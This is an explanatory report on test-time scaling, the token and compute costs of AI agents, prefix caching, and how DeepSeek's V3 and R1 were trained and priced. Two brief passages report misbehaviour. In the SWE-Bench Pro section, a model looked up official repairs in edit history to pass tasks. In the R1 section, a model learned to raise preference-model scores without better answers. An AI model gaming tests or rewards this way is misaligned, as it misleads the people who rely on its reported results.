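In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Before answering, it writes a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, whereas GPT-4 and most other models of the time usually began answering straight away. OpenAI reported that o1's results on hard mathematics kept improving as the model spent longer on each problem. Developers who wanted fewer errors had mostly planned larger training runs, but with o1 they could also use more compute each time the finished model ran.

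Researchers call this test-time scaling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes three forms of it, none of which changes the model itself:

- The model makes one attempt but reasons for longer, as o1 does.
- The model makes several complete attempts, and software picks one of them, for example the most common answer.
- Software scores unfinished attempts and spends further compute on the promising ones.

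"Scaling" here refers to any relation between budget and results, including cases in which a larger budget makes the results worse.

An agent can also use compute to run more rounds of the agent loop. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report, takes 5 to 30 minutes per task, and the company's computer-use agent may take hundreds of steps.

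### Where the extra compute goes

Longer reasoning is the simplest source of extra compute. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, it uses about ten times as much compute as it would to write the answer alone. An agent may reason like this on every round.

Many developers now offer a setting called effort, which lets users choose how much a model reasons. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at several effort settings and compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high effort. Longer reasoning was only part of the difference. At extra-high effort, the agent also ran the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7, and the charge for input tokens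 rose from $0.17 to $0.60, which was about 44% of the increase in total cost.

Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. GPT-5.6-luna, another OpenAI model, averaged 21.5 model runs per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low reasoning effort. It solved these tasks at both settings but cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning.

Retries add more rounds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in the same scaffold on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, with four runs per task. All eight models solved the same 230 tasks and failed the same 100. They generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million extra tokens per task, while Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, used about 2 million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize a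 hopeless task, so they keep exploring and rereading. Even on tasks that every model solved, about half of the more expensive models' file views and edits were repeats on the same file.

Some systems also run several agents at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and typically starts three to five sub-agents. A complex question might need more than ten. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, until the engineers added rules about how many to use. Running sub-agents in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, but it doesn't cut compute in the same way.

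### How a growing context adds up

In long tasks, most of the tokens an agent processes come from the model rereading the same context. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and other material, and each round adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The model reads 10,000 tokens in the first round, 12,000 in the second and 108,000 in the fiftieth. By then it has read 2.95 million tokens, although its context is only 108,000 tokens long.

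If S is the number of tokens at the start, g the number added per round and n the number of rounds, then:

**Input tokens = n × S + g × n(n − 1) / 2**

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds, so going from 50 rounds to 100 raises the total from 2.95 million to 10.9 million. The growth of input tokens is quadratic when each round adds a similar amount, although Bai and colleagues call it exponential.

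Much of this rereading repeats earlier work. When a model processes a token, it calculates numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to relate later tokens to this one. These stay the same when more text follows, so the serving software can store them instead of recalculating them, a technique called prefix caching. In the 50-round example, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million input tokens are new, and the software can reuse its earlier work on the rest.

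AI companies pass on part of the saving. Bai and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 prices as $1.25 per million new input tokens and $0.125 per million stored ones. At these prices, the input for the 50-round task costs about $0.49 instead of $3.69, or 7.5 times less. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks.

| Rounds | Input tokens | New tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching | Reduction |
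|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 | $0.24 | $0.06 | 4.3 times |
| 50 | 2.95 million | 108,000 | $3.69 | $0.49 | 7.5 times |
| 100 | 10.9 million | 208,000 | $13.63 | $1.60 | 8.5 times |

Caching reduces the computation by more than it reduces the price. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process the agent's 2.95 million tokens without caching. With caching, it processes only 108,000 tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 27 times less. A chatbot that processes 1,000 tokens needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the agent uses roughly 2,950 times as much compute without caching and 108 times as much with it.

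### What caching does not save

The 2-FLOP rule leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, and caching doesn't remove that work. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, and each layer represents a token with 8,192 numbers. Relating one new token to a context of L tokens takes about 4 × 80 × 8,192 × L FLOP. At about 53,000 tokens, this equals the 140 billion FLOP that the rule gives for everything else. At 108,000 tokens it is twice as much, so new tokens late in a long task take considerably more computation than early ones.

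The stored numbers also take up memory. In Llama 3.1 70B they need about 330 kilobytes per token, at two bytes per number, so a 108,000-token context fills about 35 gigabytes. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran this model on eight chips with 40 gigabytes of memory each. The model takes up about 140 of the 320 gigabytes, which leaves room for about five such contexts at once, or many more short chats.

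A shortage of memory can undo some of the benefit. *KAIROS* (2026), which proposes a way to save electricity when running agents, reports that slowing the chips too far can make the accumulated contexts outgrow the chips' memory. Presumably, tasks take longer to finish, so more of them stay open at once. Moving the data to and from slower memory then reduces speed and energy efficiency.

Caching also works only when the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. If the scaffold edits an early instruction, the model has to process everything after it again. Compaction has a similar effect, because the model has not yet processed the new summary. The stored results also expire, so an agent waiting for a slow tool may lose them. At the rate Bai and colleagues used for Anthropic's models, they expire after five minutes.

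Finally, the model has to write its output one token at a time, which uses the chip less efficiently than processing many input tokens at once. At GPT-5's prices, an output token costs as much as 80 stored input tokens. Either input or output can therefore make up most of the bill. Bai and colleagues found that reading stored tokens was the largest cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, studied 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks, with caching covering 96.3% of the input. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Shortening the context would have saved Smékal relatively little compared with getting the agent to finish in fewer rounds.

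### From 4 times to 3,500 times a chat

Published estimates of how many more tokens agents use than chatbots vary widely. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Less than a year later, Bai and colleagues reported that their coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single question that tests reasoning about code.

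Kim and colleagues measured the load on the hardware more directly. They ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one chip and raised the number of requests per second until delays grew sharply. The chip could handle 6.4 chatbot requests per second, compared with 2.6 for an agent that answered questions using Wikipedia and 1.2 for one that shopped on a test website.

| Source | Agent | Baseline | Agent's use relative to the baseline |
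|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agents in the company's own data | Chats | 4 times the tokens |
| Anthropic | Multi-agent systems in the same data | Chats | 15 times the tokens |
| Bai and colleagues | Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified | Conversations about code | 1,200 times the tokens |
| Bai and colleagues | The same coding agents | Single questions about code | 3,500 times the tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Small-model agents on short tasks | Chatbot requests | 2.5 to 5.3 times the chip capacity |

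These results can all be right because the tasks and baselines are so different. If a chat uses 2,500 tokens, an agent that starts with 2,500 and adds 850 per round reads about 10,000 in three rounds, or 4 times as many. The 50-round agent from the earlier example reads 2.95 million, or 1,180 times as many. The two agents differ mainly in how many rounds they run, and a quick web search needs far fewer rounds than a repair to a large program.

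Token totals also depend on the counting method. Bai and colleagues count a token every time the model reads it, even when caching means that rereading it takes little computation. Counting each token only once would divide the 50-round agent's total by 27. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts tokens or which tasks its averages cover, so its figures are mainly a rough guide to its own products in mid-2025.

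No single multiplier converts chatbot use into agent use. An agent on a long coding task can realistically use hundreds or thousands of times as many tokens as a chatbot, but the increase in compute is much smaller when caching works well. For short tasks, both multipliers may be in single digits.

Even for a particular task, it is hard to predict how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues found that, across four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and up to 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Experts' estimates of difficulty helped only a little. Of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The models weren't much better at predicting their own token use. Their estimates were usually too low, and the correlation with actual use never rose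 above 0.39.

Smékal had more success predicting costs with a trial run. After one low-effort run costing 11 cents, predictions of the same task's cost under other instructions and effort settings had a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. The study covered only five tasks, so other kinds of work may be less predictable. Smékal also found that cutting a detailed task description down to a short account of the user's need raised costs by 29.7%, probably because the agent had to work out the missing details.

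### Delay and energy

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of using a model. The simplest reasons step by step and answers in one run, without tools. The others are a plain agent loop, a loop in which the model reviews its own mistakes, an agent that plans several tool calls in advance, and one that explores many possible sequences of actions before choosing. The agents ran the model 9.2 times as often as the simplest method on average, and the exploring agent ran it 71 times per request. (The 9.2 can't be a simple average that includes the exploring agent, which would push it higher.)

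On these short tasks, agents were sometimes as fast as a chatbot. The plain loop averaged 9.6 seconds on the Wikipedia questions and 5.3 seconds on the shopping tasks, while most chatbot answers took no more than 9.7 seconds. But the agents' times varied much more. When the researchers allowed more rounds, accuracy and average delay eventually leveled off, while the delay for the slowest 5% of requests kept growing. On a few tasks, the agent used every round it was given with little benefit.

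Tools took up about 30% of the total time, and the model usually has to wait for their results. When the chip handled one request at a time, slow tools left it idle for up to 54.5% of the time. Operators can fill these gaps by working on several requests at once. This increased the number of Wikipedia questions answered per second 25-fold, although each question took about twice as long on average.

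Caching helped agents most when many requests shared the chip. For a single request, it cut the time spent running the model by only 15.7%, because generating output took most of that time. With many requests, it multiplied the agents' throughput by an average of 5.62, compared with 1.03 for the chatbot, because long stretches of rereading for one request no longer held up all the others.

A Digital Trends headline about the KAIST study called agents over a hundred times worse on energy. A multiple that large probably doesn't apply to every kind of agent, since some designs ran the model far more often than others. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which measured electricity use on several software tasks, also found that more complex agents generally used more energy, and that adding agents usually raised energy use substantially. However, a single agent used slightly less energy than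 a model without an agent setup when writing code on one of the two servers, and when analyzing logs on both. An agent may sometimes save energy by reaching the answer more directly.

### Whether more inference compute makes better agents

If extra inference compute made agents reliably better, developers would have a strong reason to keep adding it. The most support for this comes from Anthropic, which tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. On Anthropic's own research test, a lead agent with sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent.

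Searching suits this approach unusually well because sub-agents can look in different places at the same time, and a correct answer is often easy to recognize. In one of Anthropic's examples, a multi-agent system listed the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while a single agent searched one at a time and failed. Anthropic warns that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on separately. It also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger improvement than doubling the older model's token budget, so better models could replace some of the extra inference compute.

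Coding gives a less favorable result. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next one and then stopped improving. The most expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Comparing runs on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't show that spending more caused the failures. The trouble may instead have raised the cost, because an agent that makes a bad mistake early will probably use more tokens trying to recover.

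Experiments that change the budget directly are more informative. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and test. In 21 of them, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. This is a fairly weak test of long reasoning, because "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Claude models. On six of the project's nine tests, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, but that comparison mixes the effect of tokens with differences between models.

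Sun and colleagues found more benefit from effort in 2026. Higher settings often solved more tasks overall, but the gains were uneven. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, gaining five tasks and losing eight. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs per task suggested that such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. These reversals therefore don't show that the extra reasoning did harm, but the buyer in this case paid more without getting more tasks solved.

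Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up the answers. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left each program's edit history in place, including the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Tests that let a model see the answers can make inference compute look more valuable than it would be on a new problem.

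Agents also checked their work more often at higher effort settings, whether or not it changed the outcome. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest tested settings, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. On tasks that it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents that checked their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the test, but more capable agents may be more likely to check.

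### Spending more only when the agent is uncertain

Diminishing returns are especially clear in web agents. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a model propose several actions at every step, and the agent carried out the most common one. They tested this on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites and takes more steps.

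| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, going from one proposal to ten used nearly ten times as many tokens and raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points, and another doubling brought no further improvement. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell with every increase, although the researchers ran that test only once. They think votes for the same action were split between slightly different wordings, which could let a worse action win.

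Voting also has a more general limit, because it reinforces the model's most common choice. Suppose there are two possible actions and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of five independent votes will be right about 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, five votes lower that to about 32%. More votes help only on steps where the right action is already the model's most likely choice, and they help little on easy steps, where the model is almost always right.

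Lee and colleagues therefore looked at how much the proposals disagreed. Failed tasks showed more disagreement than successful ones, and the difference grew in later steps. They also tried having the model read the proposals and choose between them in an extra run. This helped when the votes were divided, but when nearly all of them agreed, the extra run sometimes overruled a correct choice. Their final method uses the extra run only when disagreement passes a set threshold. It beat majority voting by up to 11.8% while using fewer tokens than methods that use the same amount on every step.

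Adjusting effort during a task avoids having to guess its difficulty beforehand. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort setting from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random. Starting at the lowest effort, and trying again at the highest only if the first attempt failed a check, was simpler and worked better. Compared with always using the highest effort, this method raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. For Kimi K3, success rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and cost fell by 30.5%.

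Part of this gain comes from the second attempt the agent got when an outside checker reported a failure. The agent at fixed high effort had only one attempt. As with the simple retries on HumanEval, this method depends on a reliable check. It also requires running the agent twice whenever the first attempt fails. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks this way, but four cost more to run than they did at the highest effort throughout.

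## December 2024 to February 2025: how DeepSeek and others cut the cost of capable models

The cost of running an agent depends on the number of tokens it uses and the cost per token. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, lowered the cost per token with two models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose language model that performed about as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model built on V3, and it matched OpenAI's o1 on several hard tests. DeepSeek published the parameters of both models and described how it trained them, so outsiders can check some of its claims about cost.

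### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A conventional, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and 58 of its 61 layers each contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. Each of these layers scores its 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. By the rules of 2 FLOP per active parameter for running and 6 for training, V3 needs about one-eighteenth as much compute per token as a dense model of the same size.

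The design also creates extra work, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, whichever experts a token uses. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, and sending tokens between chips took about as long as the computation. So its engineers wrote software that does both at once, and they limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also had to stop the model from sending most tokens to a few experts, which would have left other chips idle. After each training step, the software slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

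Multi-head latent attention mainly reduces the memory needed to run the model with a long context. V3 is trained to compress the stored keys and values for each token to 576 numbers per layer. Without compression, the same attention layout would need 32,768. At two bytes per number, V3 uses about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 330 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. The 108,000-token context of the 50-round agent would take up 7.6 gigabytes instead of the 35 needed with Llama, so the same memory could hold four to five times as many agents' contexts. The compression doesn't save arithmetic, because V3 still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones.

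Eight-bit arithmetic lowers training costs and can lower running costs too. The model needs just as many operations, but in theory the chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers that most developers used, and each number takes half the memory. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can spoil the precision of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, and regularly moved running totals into more precise arithmetic. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

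During training, multi-token prediction uses an additional module to predict the token after next, which adds some computation to each step but gives the model more to learn from. When DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters, the score on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. The module may therefore improve the model for a given amount of text.

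After training, the same module can speed up text generation. It predicts one token ahead, and the main model checks the prediction while producing its own next token. The predictions are right 85% to 90% of the time, and V3 generates about 1.8 times as many tokens per second as it would without them. This can lower running costs because the checks use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

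### Whether the $5.6 million figure is credible

DeepSeek reports that V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The low figure alarmed investors in AI hardware, but the basic rule for training compute suggests that it is credible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

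**Training compute ≈ 6 × (37 billion) × (14.8 trillion) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A well-run cluster can achieve that rate, which is roughly a third of the H800's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its maximum in 8-bit. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but the company is the only source for the number of training tokens.

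By the same rule, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times as much as V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15.6 trillion tokens, but as a dense model it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek compared the two models before fine-tuning, and V3 scored higher on most tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 61.6% to Llama's 49.0%.

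Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, separately estimated from the model's dimensions that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The close match with DeepSeek's figures is partly luck. Press counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation rather than the usual two, which makes the total too low. He also assumes that most of the training used contexts of 32,000 tokens, which makes it too high, since DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on contexts of at most 4,000. The simpler calculation still supports his conclusion that V3 is consistent with earlier scaling laws. V3 was cheap to train for its size mainly because it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time.

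The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek says that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and because it is based on a rental price for chip time, it also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek's report describes some of the excluded experiments, in which the company trained about a dozen smaller models on roughly 0.5 to 1.3 trillion tokens each to test 8-bit arithmetic, multi-token prediction and the method for balancing the experts. By the 6-FLOP rule, those runs add up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the final run, and would have cost about $1 million at the same price per operation. DeepSeek is unlikely to have published every experiment, so the true total is probably higher.

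Estimates of the company's overall spending are far larger. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated DeepSeek's total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and a company uses its servers for many models and experiments, so the figure is not the cost of V3. A team that already had the training method, the data and access to a cluster might repeat V3's final training run for about $5.6 million. Developing the method cost much more, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

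### How V3 compares with the long-run trend

Epoch AI estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance has fallen about threefold each year. This is the same 200% annual improvement that made Cotra's 2020 forecast of training requirements too high. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used about a tenth of the compute. At the usual rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in five months, and a tenfold reduction would take about two years.

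Epoch AI nevertheless treats V3 as an example of the trend, not a break from it. One reason to agree is that Llama is easy to beat on efficiency. Meta chose a dense design even though mixture of experts dates from 1991, so much of V3's advantage came from applying an older idea at very large scale. A comparison with the most efficient model of mid-2024 would show a smaller gain.

According to Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that DeepSeek had cut training costs eightfold but that its performance was behind the best models by a factor of two. The net gain was about fourfold, close to what he would have expected from normal progress. Amodei runs a competitor, and his factor of two is a judgment rather than a measurement. Still, his estimate and Epoch AI's both suggest that V3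 was at most somewhat ahead of the trend, and the tenfold saving over Llama shouldn't be read as the gain from five months of progress.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

When OpenAI released o1, it did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in January 2025 and in revised form in the journal *Nature* that September, describes how to train a reasoning model using only questions and a way to check the answers. The researchers started with the pre-trained V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Software compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran the program it wrote against a set of tests. Correct answers earned a reward. Nobody graded the model's reasoning or showed it how to solve the problems.

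The training method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
2. Software checks each attempt and gives it a score.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group:

   **Advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation**

4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

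If four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time.

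GRPO needs less memory and computation than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method at the time. PPO trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. GRPO doesn't necessarily produce a better model. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse with its default settings but almost as well after careful tuning.

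The first result was R1-Zero, an experimental model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model was cheap to make, but its answers grew much longer during training and so used more tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, because attempts in which the model reconsidered its work evidently earned more rewards.

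R1-Zero built on V3, whose pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in that text included answers written by OpenAI's models, but say that DeepSeek did not add such material deliberately. In their view, pre-trained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and reinforcement learning brings it out. A weaker base model might gain much less from the same training.

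R1-Zero was also awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. The finished R1 went through four further stages, again starting from V3's base model:

- fine-tuning on several thousand readable examples of reasoning
- reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers
- fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning
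- a second round of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning problems and general requests

In the last stage, some of the rewards came from models that predict which answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this was feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training on them the model tended to learn ways to raise its score without giving better answers.

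### What R1 cost to train and use

Training R1 took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, the fine-tuning examples for $10,000 and R1 itself for $82,000. The total is about 5% of V3's reported cost. It excludes the cost of training V3, on which R1 was built, and of preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. The two models together cost about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's accounting.

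Early accounts sometimes confused the two figures. Bruegel, for example, wrote in March 2025 that the low cost claimed for R1 covered only fine-tuning. But the $5.6 million figure most people quoted was for V3 and included pre-training. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of the R1 stage until later that year.

Reinforcement learning was cheap in this case, but it appears to have used the chips inefficiently. R1-Zero generated 512 attempts per training step, or about 5.3 million in all. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Over 101,000 chip-hours, that works out to about a tenth of the speed that the same kind of chip achieved in V3's pre-training. The average length is a guess, and the calculation leaves out some of the work, but a large gap is plausible because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time,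 and a few very long attempts can delay the rest of the batch.

DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 60 cents with o1 and 2 cents with R1.

R1's price may have covered the cost of running it. By the 2-FLOP rule, generating a million tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would cost about 12 cents if the chips ran as efficiently as they did in pre-training. They run much less efficiently when generating text, but DeepSeek charged $2.19, about 18 times as much. OpenAI's costs are harder to infer from its price, because o1 had few competitors before R1 and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40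 per million output tokens. The 27-fold price difference between o1 and R1 was therefore a poor measure of how far DeepSeek's technology was ahead.

### Distillation and the cheap replications

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used R1's 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Bruegel instead lists Qwen and Llama, and probably o1, among the sources of the 800,000 examples, although Qwen and Llama were the students.

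This kind of training needs very little compute. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and the researchers made two or three training passes over them. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that takes between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the chips ran as fast as they did in V3's pre-training and each cost $2 an hour, the training would cost between $2,700 and $4,000.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen model of this size, which brought its AIME score to 47.0%. The version trained to imitate R1 reached 72.6%. A small model apparently learns more from a strong model's solutions than from its own trial and error, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek used. Only developers with access to a strong model can train a small one by imitation.

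A student model can also learn to write long answers like its teacher's. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test in which DeepSeek fine-tuned an older model, V2.5, either on short solutions or on reasoning distilled from an internal version of R1. The distilled reasoning raised the score on 500 MATH problems from 74.6% to 83.2%, but it also lengthened the average answer from 769 tokens to 1,510, which made an answer cost about twice as much to generate.

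Academic groups soon showed that they could get some of the same gains for even less money:

- **Sky-T1**, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared in January 2025, shortly before R1. The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 examples for about $450. The reasoning in those examples came from QwQ, Alibaba's own reasoning model.
- **TinyZero**, also from Berkeley, used reinforcement learning without a teacher. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to check its work while solving a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The training cost less than $30, but the model learned only this narrow kind of task.
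- **s1**, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, followed at the end of the month. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

Bruegel called s1 a new record for cheap training. The s1 researchers also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer. When the model was about to stop, the software added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and corrected a mistake. On the AIME, s1 scored 56.7%, compared with 26.7% for the Qwen model it started with and 60.0% for Google's teacher model.

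The seven chip-hours also leave out nearly all the compute behind the model. Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version, slightly more than V3 used and about 400,000 times as much as s1's fine-tuning. The researchers could spend so little because Alibaba had already paid for the base model and Google for the teacher.

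These projects made reasoning models available to people with small budgets, but they provide little evidence about the cost of going beyond the best existing models. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes distillation, which largely gives more developers access to existing abilities, from V3's improvements to model design, which should also help developers who train larger models.

### What R1 could not yet do as an agent

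R1 reasoned well about fully stated problems, but it had little training in finding information, using tools or responding to results. Guo and colleagues report that it couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it was worse than existing models at producing output in a required structure, which matters because the scaffold can't run a tool call it can't parse. Nearly all of R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples were a single question and answer, rather than the many rounds of an agent loop.

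R1's training improved its results more on some tests than on others. Codeforces is a website for programming contests, and its figures are the percentage of human competitors each model beat. Aider Polyglot tests how well models edit code in several programming languages.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.0% | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
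| Codeforces (contest programming) | 20.3% | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50.8% | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 45.3% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

R1 doubled V3's score in mathematics but raised the score in software repair by only about seven percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had the lowest scores in mathematics and contest programming but the highest in software repair. Competition scores were evidently a poor guide to practical engineering. Some caution is necessary because DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

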